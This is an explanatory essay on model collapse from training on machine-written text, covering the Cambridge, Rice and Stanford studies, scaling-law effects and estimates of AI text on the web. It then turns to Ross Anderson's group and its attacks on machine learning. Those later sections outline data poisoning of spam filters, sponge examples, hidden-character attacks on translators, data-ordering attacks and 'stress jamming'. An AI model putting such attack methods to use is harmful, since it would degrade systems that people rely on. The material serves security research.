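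Black-tailed and white-tailed jackrabbits exist, but jackrabbits with the other tail colours in the list do not. The list shows both kinds of change the team had measured, because it repeats a predictable pattern and fills it with things that do not appear in the real data.

The model was unreliable from the start. Generation 0, which had learned from real text, described an "18th-century" church as dating from the late 19th century. The passage is also a single example that the authors chose, so the perplexities are better evidence of how far the models declined.

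### Mad cows and cross-hatched faces

A group at Rice University was studying the same problem and released its paper on 4 July 2023, about five weeks after *The Curse of Recursion*. The conference version, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), calls the condition Model Autophagy Disorder. "Autophagy" means eating oneself, and the abbreviation refers to mad cow disease, which spread among cattle whose feed contained the remains of other cattle. Richard Baraniuk, who led the group, said in Rice University's *Breaking MAD* that he found this name more apt than "model collapse".

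The Rice group worked mainly on image generators and trained a new one from scratch in each generation. When generators learned from pictures of faces made by earlier ones, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the first pictures became stronger with each generation. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the digits were illegible by generation 10.

They compared three ways of choosing the training data:

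- With only generated images, either the quality or the variety of the pictures declined.
- With generated images and a fixed set of real ones, the decline was slower but still happened.
- With generated images and enough new real ones in every generation, the models did not decline.

Alemohammad and colleagues also proved half of the theorem in *Nature*, that the variance of a repeatedly fitted Gaussian falls to zero. They cited Shumailov and colleagues for the other half, that the Gaussian's distance from the original distribution grows.

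The group's main addition was to study what happens when people select the best output. Users of image generators often discard poor pictures or choose settings that give up variety for quality. The group represented this for a Gaussian by multiplying the variance by a number $\lambda$ before drawing each generation's samples. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, just over half the variance is gone after two generations, because $0.7^2 = 0.49$. With 100 random samples and no selection, losing half the variance takes 69 generations. In the image experiments, selection kept the quality high but made the variety decline faster.

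They criticised *The Curse of Recursion* for leaving out this kind of selection and for only fine-tuning its language models. The first criticism applies to the Gaussians and the handwritten digits but less to the language model, because beam search already selects likely output.

Others had raised similar concerns. According to Suresh and colleagues, two groups had reported that image generators got worse as the share of generated images in their training data rose. In February 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web and pointed out that copies of copies get worse. Anderson acknowledged on the blog that he and his co-authors noticed Chiang's article only after releasing their paper. He thought their contribution was working out the mathematics and showing that the effect was universal.

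### Why human data would become more valuable

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must keep access to the original data and continue collecting new data that models did not generate. They expected records of real people using AI systems to become more valuable. They were particularly concerned about models losing information about rare events, because these often involve marginalised groups and the loss makes models less fair to them.

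They also argued that collapse gives an advantage to companies that moved first. A company that copied the web before 2022 has a large collection of human-written text that a newcomer can't easily get. On the blog, Anderson added that companies that control the places where people interact with computers also have an advantage, and noted that AI start-ups were already "hammering" the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, for training data. He compared the spread of machine-written text to plastic in the oceans and carbon dioxide in the air. Pollution is the standard example of an externality, a cost that falls on others, and he had long studied such costs in security. A company that fills the web with generated text saves money, while everyone who later trains on the web has to deal with the results.

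To avoid training on machine-written text, a developer has to know where each document came from, and the authors said it was unclear how anyone could track this at scale. They suggested that the companies that build and run language models share the information needed to identify their output. They did not explain why competing companies would agree to this, or how it would cover models that people run on their own computers.

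The authors compared the problem with content farms, which pay people to write many poor articles to attract visitors from search engines. Google responded by ranking such pages lower, and the search engine DuckDuckGo removed them. Both judged whether a site was trustworthy, without working out who or what had written each page. A developer could choose training data in the same way, but language models produce text on a much larger scale than content farms did.

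### Gibberish in the headlines

The story reached the press within weeks of the first version, with coverage by VentureBeat, Business Insider and the BBC World Service. University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn* compared collapse to photocopying a photocopy. The Atlantic's *AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself* compared it to a cassette copied too many times, and quoted Papernot on why a model needs to know about every possible word, however rare. Anderson imagined a model trained on Mozart that produces music without the sparkle. He called this music "Salieri", after Mozart's contemporary, and asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like.

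These comparisons explain how errors build up, but a photocopier loses detail on every page, whereas a model mainly loses what is rare. They also leave out the effect of mixing in real data, which was large in the experiments.

Some of the strongest claims about collapse came from the researchers or their institutions. Anderson wrote on the blog that text becomes garbage "within a few generations", although the paper he was announcing had found only early signs of collapse in language models. When the *Nature* version came out, Gal's Oxford college, Christ Church, described collapse as AI "spiralling into the abyss" in *Could machine learning models cause their own collapse*.

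Scimex's summary for journalists, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, used the passage on medieval architecture as its example, and many readers first learned of the research through the model's output about jackrabbits. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* wrongly reported that the researchers had built their own language model, when they had fine-tuned Meta's, and that the last model repeated one phrase about jackrabbits continuously. It also described the research as only about language models, though the team had tested generated images of digits as well. It explained early collapse correctly and mentioned that keeping human text might prevent the problem.

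Science News compared the process to a game of telephone and reported that the decline was minor when the team kept some of the original data. Shumailov told the magazine that ordinary users were unlikely to notice model collapse, because companies that sell AI tools check their data closely and would catch a problem early. He thought people building models on a smaller scale faced a greater risk.

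## Does model collapse threaten models as they are really trained?

A breakdown as severe as the jackrabbit example is unlikely in a commercial language model, because developers keep their old human-written data when they add new text from the web. More plausibly, machine-written text may reduce how much a model gains from extra training data, and models may gradually lose rare knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues warned only about "indiscriminate use" of generated text, but in most of their experiments they discarded the real data after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do.

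### Replacing old data or adding to it

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, many of them at Stanford, made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacement, where each model is trained only on the output of the one before it, with accumulation, where each model is trained on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The simplest version has a single unknown number, $w$, and a set of noisy measurements of it. The first model averages the measurements and gets $w + e_1$, where $e_1$ is the error from the noise. It then generates the same number of artificial measurements, centred on that estimate. These contain new noise, which adds a second error, $e_2$, so their average is $w + e_1 + e_2$.

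- Under replacement, the second model sees only the artificial set, so its estimate is $w + e_1 + e_2$. Every later generation adds another error of the same typical size.
- Under accumulation, the second model averages the real and artificial sets and gets $w + e_1 + e_2/2$. The third model gets $w + e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3$, and so on.

Halving an error divides its square by four. For a model with $d$ weights, $T$ examples from each generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error after $n$ generations is

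$$\text{replacement:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

$$\text{accumulation:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. With 10 weights, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the error starts at 0.1. After 100 generations it reaches 10 under replacement but only 0.16 under accumulation.

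Accumulation limits the damage, but it doesn't make the artificial data useful. In this example, the error never falls below 0.1, even though the training set grows a hundredfold. A hundred times as much real data would have cut the error to about 0.001.

The real data matter more than the size of the collection. Replacing the data with artificial sets that grow in proportion to the number of generations slows the rise in error but never stops it, as with the Cambridge bell curves.

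### Children's stories and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totalling about 470 million tokens. The table shows the models' loss (the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so lower is better) on stories they hadn't seen. "Larger sets" means that the researchers replaced the data but generated as much as the accumulated collection contained.

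| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 4, replaced with larger sets | Generation 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same model, less random output | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested | 9.85 |
| Same model, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

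The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, and by the eighth generation one was producing nonexistent words such as "possibilitant". They improved slightly when the data accumulated instead, perhaps because a larger collection also meant more training steps.

In the second row, where the models chose their words less randomly, replacement did far more harm, and perplexity rose from about 6 to about 19,000. Some of the decline the Cambridge team measured therefore probably came from its use of beam search, which also makes word choice less random.

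These experiments show that average performance need not break down, at least over a few generations of small models. They are a weaker test of whether rare knowledge survives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in language simple enough for kindergarten children, so the stories contained few rare cases to lose.

The image experiments were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating a single type of face. Under accumulation, they still generated both men and women, but the team noticed that glasses and other accessories no longer seemed to appear. The error also rose slowly. The last model could still reproduce glasses when given a picture of someone wearing them, so it had not lost them completely. Even so, this looks like early collapse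 in the Cambridge sense, and it happened with all the real pictures still in the training data.

An image study by Gonzalo Martínez and others had found rapid decline even though data accumulated, apparently when each generation added twice as much artificial data as the existing collection held. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the discrepancy for later research.

### Why extra data may stop helping

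Developers spend heavily on data and computing because of scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined how machine-written text would change those laws. Later that year, in *Strong Model Collapse*, they concluded that even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

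They too used linear regression. With plenty of data, the error is roughly

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $n$ is now the total number of examples, $p$ is the share that is synthetic, and $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data reduces only the first part. The second part comes from averaging two rules. If a tenth of the examples follow a slightly wrong rule, the model ends up about a tenth of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, and squaring that distance gives $0.1^2 \times c^2$.

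The table applies this formula to a model with 100 weights, with $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1.

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 10 percent synthetic data, going from 1 million to 100 million examples barely reduces the error. With 1 percent, the error also levels off, but at a hundredth of that value. Dohmatob and colleagues are therefore right that 1 percent is enough to halt progress eventually. Their introduction also says that small quantities of synthetic data can make a model produce gibberish, but the formula doesn't support that.

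The result depends on several assumptions:

- The synthetic share stays the same as the training set grows.
- The mismatch $c^2$ stays the same too, however much real data exists.
- The developer trains on everything without filtering it.
- The model is a linear regression or a simplified neural network, and its average error is what matters.

The assumption about $c^2$ is the easiest to question, because newer models write better text than older ones. But better text isn't necessarily closer to what people write. Text from a chatbot that always answers politely and correctly would still represent the variety of human writing poorly.

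The researchers also tried giving the synthetic examples less weight. When real data were plentiful, the best weight was close to zero, which is almost the same as discarding the synthetic examples.

Experiments with neural networks partly supported the theory. On handwritten digits, improvement slowed and then stopped as the share of synthetic data rose. In a language test, the team trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and GPT-2's imitations of them. The imitations slowed improvement, but the researchers did not observe a plateau, though they expected one to follow.

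*Strong Model Collapse* is consistent with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a single model's error keeps falling as its training set grows. Error can stop growing across generations without falling as data is added. In the earlier regression example, accumulation held the error between 0.1 and 0.16 while the data grew a hundredfold, so the models neither broke down nor improved. A developer who keeps the real data can avoid a breakdown and still gain little from the machine-written text in each new copy of the web.

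### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the disagreement is about what the word means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical review of the field, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Schaeffer had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so he was not a neutral observer. The definitions fall into three groups:

- Average error rises sharply, rises at all, or rises without limit.
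- The output changes shape. Its variety shrinks to nothing, separate types of data vanish or blend together, rare cases disappear, or things appear that the real data never contained.
- Extra training data becomes less valuable than a scaling law would predict.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. When the Rice University group trained a series of face generators on a growing collection of real and generated pictures, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The Rice group treated any increase as a failure and concluded that keeping real pictures only delayed the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error that keeps growing, and concluded that the generators had avoided it.

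Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise *The Curse of Recursion* for changing its definition of collapse partway through. It first describes collapse as the loss of rare cases and the blending of different types, but its theorem is about distance from the original data, which grows because the average drifts. In its language experiment, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above where it started. They argue that this counts as collapse only because the later models also produced strange new text. This criticism is a little unfair, since the later text also showed signs that rare cases were disappearing.

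They forecast that average error won't explode, because real data stays available and training sets keep getting larger and cleaner. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But they expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they think scaling laws may change.

Words that occur only once in a collection of training data can disappear in the next generation of models, however large the collection is. It is therefore too optimistic to calculate that, for a collection as large as the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That calculation uses the simple model of word frequencies from *The Curse of Recursion*, in which the number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety.

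*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises another problem with average error. A laboratory trains only one series of models, so an average over many hypothetical series is of little use. The paper instead defines collapse by the probability that a series ends up far from the truth. Unlike the average in the *Nature* theorem, this measure can't be distorted by a few extreme runs.

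### Checking the data before training

In the regression examples, synthetic data can't help because everything in it comes from the model's own estimate and random noise. A check from outside the model can add information. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems and 40 are right. Training on all 100 would reinforce its mistakes. If a program checks the answers and keeps only the 40 correct ones, the new training set is more accurate than the model that wrote it.

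*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) summarises experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data did much better than unfiltered synthetic data, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written examples. These results are compatible with *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes that nobody filters the data. In that paper's formula, good verification reduces the mismatch $c^2$.

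*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on synthetic data filtered by a verifier, again for linear regression. Filtering can improve a model in the short term, but the result depends on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it selects. A biased verifier can pass its errors on to the model.

Verification is easiest where a computer can test the answer, as with program code or formal proofs. It is much harder for an essay or a description of a town, where the "verifier" is usually another model or a person's taste. Selection by taste may speed up the loss of variety, as it did in the Rice group's image experiments. A filter that removes everything unusual would also speed up that loss in text.

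### How much of the web is machine-written?

Public web data now contains the kind of synthetic text that these theories assume. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. They estimated that by August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from close to zero before 2022.

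Figures from other studies range from 10 percent to about half. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also used Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

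| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All archived pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages in English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived pages in English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
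| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

Most of the differences come from what the researchers counted. New pages contain more machine-written text than the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before 2022. This also explains how the machine-written share of new articles could hold steady, as Axios reported, while the share of the whole archive rose by about 8 percentage points a year. The Pew Research Center's figure of 35 percent is also limited because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random sample.

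The gap between 32.8 and 10 percent is harder to explain, because both studies used the same detector, Open Pangram, on English pages from the same archive. Visokay and colleagues added another detector, corrected for both false alarms and missed text, and included pages that AI had only edited. The Pew team counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship and didn't make these corrections. The studies don't show how much each difference matters, so the true figure is quite uncertain.

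Machine-written text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages at the most heavily linked sites, such as large platforms and institutions, and on 27.5 percent at the least linked, such as small businesses and personal sites. The share was about 6 percent on American university and government domains. A developer who favours well-known sites would collect less machine-written text, but would miss the small sites where some rare knowledge probably is.

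These measurements support parts of both theories. Real pages remain available alongside machine-written ones, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed, and the synthetic share isn't shrinking towards zero, which is the condition for strong model collapse. With a synthetic share of 24 percent, the second part of the formula would be about 6 percent of $c^2$, because $0.24^2 \approx 0.06$. Nobody knows $c^2$ for web text, or how well a formula for linear regression describes a large language model.

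Developers filter web text before training on it, but the filters are imperfect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to frustrate AI companies, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The researchers rebuilt the filters behind FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl, and found that 3 percent of the archived maze pages got through. One such page, which has a line about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", is in FineWeb itself. Fluent text from a modern chatbot should be much harder for such filters to catch.

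### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also make synthetic data deliberately, by having models rewrite web pages in a cleaner style or write textbook-like articles on chosen subjects. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested both kinds in large-scale training, in different mixtures with ordinary web text. It covers a single round of training, so it bears on whether synthetic data helps the next model, not on what happens after many generations.

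Too much generated text can still harm a model. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) trained small models on mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks and stories. As the synthetic share rose, the models became worse at predicting human text, and their scores on other tasks slowly declined. For a model with 237 million weights, the average score on six tests fell from 33.6 with 25 percent synthetic data to 32.7 with only synthetic data. This loss is small for such a large change in the mixture, and much milder than the collapse into gibberish described in headlines.

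Leading models have improved greatly since 2023, while machine-written text spread across the web and laboratories used more synthetic data. This is strong evidence against the prediction that such text would soon make new models useless, but only weak evidence against the claim in *Strong Model Collapse*, because laboratories also used more computing power, better filters and new training methods. The models might have improved even faster on cleaner data, but laboratories rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell.

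Later stages of training are probably less exposed. Dolezal and colleagues point out that these stages mostly use newly made data or feedback from an environment, such as whether a program runs, rather than text from the open web. They see the main risk in pretraining.

### Variety and rare knowledge

A model's average scores can rise even as it forgets unusual things, so variety needs to be examined separately. Dolezal and colleagues compared the meaning of English web pages published between August 2022 and May 2025. Pages that AI wrote or helped write were 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were, and the web as a whole was more uniform in months with more AI text.

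They didn't find significant evidence that writing styles had become more alike or that the web had become less accurate, although most of the Americans they surveyed believed both. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect. The study also examined only the text that future models may learn from, and didn't test whether any model had become worse.

More machine-written text doesn't necessarily reduce variety by every measure. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI-written news articles were less similar to human-written ones on average, which added variety. But the AI articles' similarity scores varied less, so they were more uniform in that respect. A few models could add a new style to the web and still push writers towards it.

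People with less common ways of speaking may lose the most. Leqi Liu told Science News that text reflecting how minority groups express themselves could become rarer, and suggested that developers deliberately include unusual material.

Diversity among models may also limit collapse. Most experiments follow a single line of models, but the web contains text from many companies' models, which don't all make the same mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that this diversity reduces the narrowing of ideas. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data from a stable source without collapsing, but one unstable source can spread errors to every model downstream. Diversity would offer less protection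 if companies' models all learned from the same few chatbots.

Keeping old data protects old knowledge better than new knowledge. A developer can keep training on a copy of the web from before 2022, which still has pages about obscure villages, minor poets and rare diseases. But that copy has nothing about an obscure event in 2026, so the developer has to find the few pages that people wrote about it among a growing number written by machines.

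## How much of this work came from thinking like a security engineer?

Security engineering mainly influenced what the group chose to attack. Anderson had spent decades studying how cash machines, electricity meters and other systems fail, and he asked similar questions about neural networks, such as how much computation a single input can require and where the random numbers come from. The techniques came largely from machine learning and hardware research. Security engineering influenced the model-collapse result less than it influenced the attacks.

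### Old lessons for new engineers

From June 2021 Anderson gave several versions of a talk called "Security Engineering and Machine Learning". He argued in the abstract (University of Edinburgh, *ICSA Colloquium/SPT Seminar*, 2024) that engineers should worry less about designing "secure" classifiers and more about designing secure systems that use classifiers as components. According to notes on his talks at the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory, he gave a later version to biomedical engineers at Stanford, on the safety and privacy of medical devices.

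In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Security engineering and machine learning*, Anderson wrote that companies had used machine learning in spam filters and fraud detectors for about twenty years, and that criminals had been attacking it all that time. Spammers, for example, poisoned the filters' training data by sending messages to accounts they controlled at the big webmail companies and marking them "not spam". He said the neural network boom after 2012 had drawn in hundreds of thousands of engineers, most of whom didn't know this history. Many of their products fell to tricks that had been around for years.

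Anderson, in *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, the slides for one version of the talk, asked designers to consider these questions:

- **Should they plan for the average case or the worst case?** Because of sponge examples, he wanted them to plan for the worst case or limit how much computation an input can use. He added that "real system engineers have known this stuff for decades".
- **Do they need to clean the input?** He thought that Microsoft, Google and IBM should have known to do this before translating text with hidden direction controls.
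- **Should machine vision be robust or fragile?** Making a network robust reduces its performance. If attacks are rare, an alarm may be a better choice.
- **Do adversarial examples have good uses?** With Markpainting, the owner of a picture can make an editing program fill a gap with an image the owner chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

Anderson had already given similar advice in 2020, in the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. He described four types of attack: poisoning the training data, making the model give wrong answers, copying the model or extracting its data, and denying service. His example of poisoning was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, who taught it racist language. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. He recommended treating a machine learning system like a web service by cleaning its inputs, having testers try to break in, and providing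 a way to report and fix flaws.

He also explained that Google had long avoided machine learning in its search rankings because the engineer in charge thought it would be too hard to work out which input had caused a particular result. If engineers caught a network of hijacked computers clicking on restaurants in Istanbul, they could change a few "if" statements more easily than they could retrain a classifier.

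### A robot that can tell it is under attack

Anderson's preference for alarms led him and Shumailov to argue, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning: Robots, Manners, and Stress*, that robots need manners. They used the example of a food-delivery robot with a smiling face on its screen, which repeatedly bumped into Shumailov in Berkeley in 2019 until he stepped off the pavement. A robot can't check the identity of every pedestrian, dog or cow it meets, so it has to judge their intentions and signal its own.

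They applied the same idea to adversarial examples. Animals relax when they feel safe and become alert when they sense a threat, because constant alertness is exhausting. Similarly, a car could drive normally until its vision system detected an adversarial image, then slow down or stop. A fragile component is useful as an early warning in a system with other sensors and a safe fallback.

Anderson and Shumailov noticed that an attacker could use this defence against its owner by filling a street with adversarial images to keep every passing robot in its cautious mode. They called this "stress jamming". If cars in a city stopped at each false threat, they would cause serious traffic problems.

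They also claimed as a general lesson that detecting attacks is much easier than building robust models. Their own experiments support this only for crude attacks, because the Taboo Trap missed most subtle ones. The advice to have a fallback is still sound, but a car can't switch to its fallback in response to an attack that the detector misses.

### What Anderson doubted about AI

Anderson was sceptical of much that companies sold as AI. In the textbook he adopted a classification by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Under it, machine learning had by 2020 made real progress on perception, such as recognising faces, and some on judgement, such as spotting spam, but none on predicting people's futures, such as who will do well in a job or commit a crime. Anderson called this a falsifiable claim and proposed to check it if he wrote a fourth edition in 2030.

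He was also concerned about who would control the technology. In the 2008 second edition, he had warned that a company using a neural network would be unable to explain its decisions to a court. By 2020 he thought machine learning was helping large technology companies entrench their power and making surveillance easier.

Anderson combined technical and political questions in his response to Apple's NeuralHash. Apple planned to use it to scan photographs on people's phones for images of child abuse and to report users with about thirty matches. Anderson pointed out that people had reverse-engineered the algorithm and could easily find different pictures with the same fingerprint. He also asked what Apple would do if an Australian court ordered it to search for other pictures, such as evidence of war crimes.

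### Do the papers show these habits?

Anderson gave the talks after the group had written many of the papers, so he may have made the research sound more planned than it was. The papers are better evidence. We would expect a security engineer to look at the worst case, the whole supply chain, neglected interfaces between components, and who has a reason to prevent failure.

*Sponge Examples* clearly considers the worst case, but doing so turned out to matter much more for language than for images. The textbook and the robots paper both say that a confusing image can slow a classifier by about 20 percent, whereas the published experiments found that sponge images barely raised energy use.

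Anderson's influence is easiest to trace in the work on the supply chain. In an interview on 12 March, sixteen days before he died, he told Mori (2024, *Professor Ross Anderson Full Interview Transcript*) that he and Shumailov had examined how developers collect data, group it into batches, generate random numbers, train the model and design its architecture. He starts his slides on data ordering by noting that, in ordinary security, many systems break when an attacker gets at the random number generator, and he asks whether the same is true of training.

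He also told Mori that he had known about this weakness since the 1980s. A friend's email encryption program, written for an estate agency, combined each message with the output of a standard random number generator. Anderson realised that anyone who could guess a few bytes of the message could reconstruct the generator. This first drew him into cryptography. A similar suspicion underlies attacks on neural networks that target the order of training data or the noise used to certify models.

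*Bad Characters* is the best example of a neglected interface, but it began partly by chance. While searching for sponge examples, the team found that a few Chinese characters in a Russian text could stall a translation system. Anderson wrote that this inspired Boucher to look more closely. Anderson had recommended cleaning the inputs to machine learning systems the year before, so he had reason to see the stall as a security flaw.

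He had pointed an earlier student, Mike Bond, to a neglected interface in much the same way. He gave Bond the manual for a cryptographic processor that banks used, told him that nothing so complicated could be secure, and asked him to find the bug. Bond's first discovery, after two weeks, was a false alarm, but he found a real flaw a week later.

Incentives influenced the group's attacks less than they influenced its work on disclosure and its warning that model collapse would favour companies that had copied the web early. Some papers show little sign of security engineering. The attacks on game-playing agents and three-dimensional scans mostly extended adversarial examples, an established machine learning topic, to new kinds of model.

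### "Security and X"

Stajano recalls Anderson joking that he periodically started afresh by thinking of "Security and X" for a new value of X. He had done this with cash machines, medical records and economics before he turned to psychology, and Stajano lists artificial intelligence as the last X.

Anderson told Mori about one such change. Serpent, a cipher he had helped design, came second in the competition for a new American encryption standard. He decided not to spend the rest of his life as "the guy who got silver in the encryption Olympics" and looked for new problems.

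This pattern suggests he brought his questions with him when he entered a new field. But his students chose much of their own work, so it is hard to know which ideas were his. Other people and sponsors also influenced the research.

The group began with images because Bosch funded the work and wanted to know whether vision systems were dependable enough for automatic emergency braking. Bosch's interest accounts for the Taboo Trap, but not for the later attacks on translation or web searches.

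The author lists show when different kinds of expertise were involved. The table covers nine of the papers and five of the most frequent authors.

| Paper | Shumailov | Zhao | Mullins | Papernot | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Taboo Trap* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Sitatapatra* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks on game-playing agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
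| *Sponge Examples* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data ordering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Markpainting* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Bad Characters* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model collapse, in *Nature* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A security engineer might ask whether an input could drain a battery, but *Sponge Examples* depends on how chips save energy, so Mullins's knowledge of processors was probably essential to answering that question.

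Papernot had studied attacks on machine learning before he worked with the group. His 2016 survey already organised the subject by confidentiality, integrity and availability, so Anderson was not the only source of security ideas. The data-ordering attack also relies on surrogate models and gradients, which are standard tools in Papernot's field.

Shumailov had unusually wide interests of his own. DLD's *Ilia Shumailov*, a conference biography from his time as a doctoral student, mentions projects in machine learning, cybercrime analysis and signal processing. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on measuring virtual-reality gamers' emotions from the electrical activity of their arm muscles. That interest fits the robots paper at least as well as Anderson's background does.

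Shumailov and Anderson both appear on all nine papers, so their influence can't be separated by comparing author lists. *Trojan Source*, which Boucher and Anderson wrote without Shumailov, also attacks a component that most people ignore. This is weak evidence that the habit did not depend on Shumailov.

Researchers outside Cambridge were also applying security engineering to machine learning. In January 2020, five months before *Sponge Examples* came out, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, which set out to build security into such systems "from a security engineering perspective". It was less common for a group with this outlook to also have people who could build the attacks and measure their effects on real hardware and commercial services, as the Cambridge group did.

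### Whose result is model collapse?

The *Nature* paper has six authors at five universities. Shumailov and colleagues give these affiliations and roles:

| Author | Affiliation | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Ilia Shumailov | Computer Science, Oxford | Proposed the idea and led the research |
| Zakhar Shumaylov | Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, Cambridge | Proposed the idea and led the research |
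| Yiren Zhao | Electrical and Electronic Engineering, Imperial College London | Developed the language-model experiments with Shumailov |
| Nicolas Papernot | University of Toronto and the Vector Institute | Supervised |
| Ross Anderson | Computer Science and Technology, Cambridge, and Informatics, Edinburgh | Supervised |
| Yarin Gal | Computer Science, Oxford | Supervised |

The paper grew out of a Cambridge collaboration, although Anderson, one of its three supervisors, was the only author still in the Cambridge security group. Shumailov and Zhao had both been doctoral students in the Computer Laboratory, and five of the six authors had worked together on data ordering.

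It is more accurate to credit the model collapse result to former Cambridge colleagues than to any one university. Accounts of who did the work differ. Christ Church, Oxford, presents it as Shumailov's research, completed in collaboration with colleagues elsewhere. The University of Toronto credited "researchers in Canada and the U.K." Stajano, writing about Anderson's life, counts it as Anderson's last research achievement.

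Whether model collapse is a security result depends on how security is defined, since there is no attacker for a threat model to describe. The model collapse paper says data poisoning can't fully explain the effect because the setting is "fundamentally different", but it later compares the spread of generated text to "long-term poisoning attacks" by troll farms and content farms, which are run by people.

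Anderson's definition of security engineering includes error and mischance as well as malice, so it covers model collapse. But under a definition that broad, almost any failure of a computer system counts as a security problem. The Rice University group found much the same effect independently, so the discovery didn't depend on Anderson's outlook.

That outlook is easier to see in what the authors said about the consequences. They asked who would keep clean data, who could trace where text came from and who would gain an advantage. Anderson went further in the interview with Mori, saying that if each GPT model learned from a web filled with the previous one's output, the result would be gibberish by GPT-7 or GPT-8, and that this limited how far companies could scale up language models. His prediction assumes developers throw away their older data, which they have no reason to do.

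### Do real attackers work this way?

Research on attacks can also go wrong by assuming cleverer attackers than the real ones. The banks in Anderson's 1993 paper made this mistake when they prepared for skilled codebreakers. An attacker who controls a developer's random number generator, or who sorts training examples by their loss, looks rather like the enemy those banks expected.

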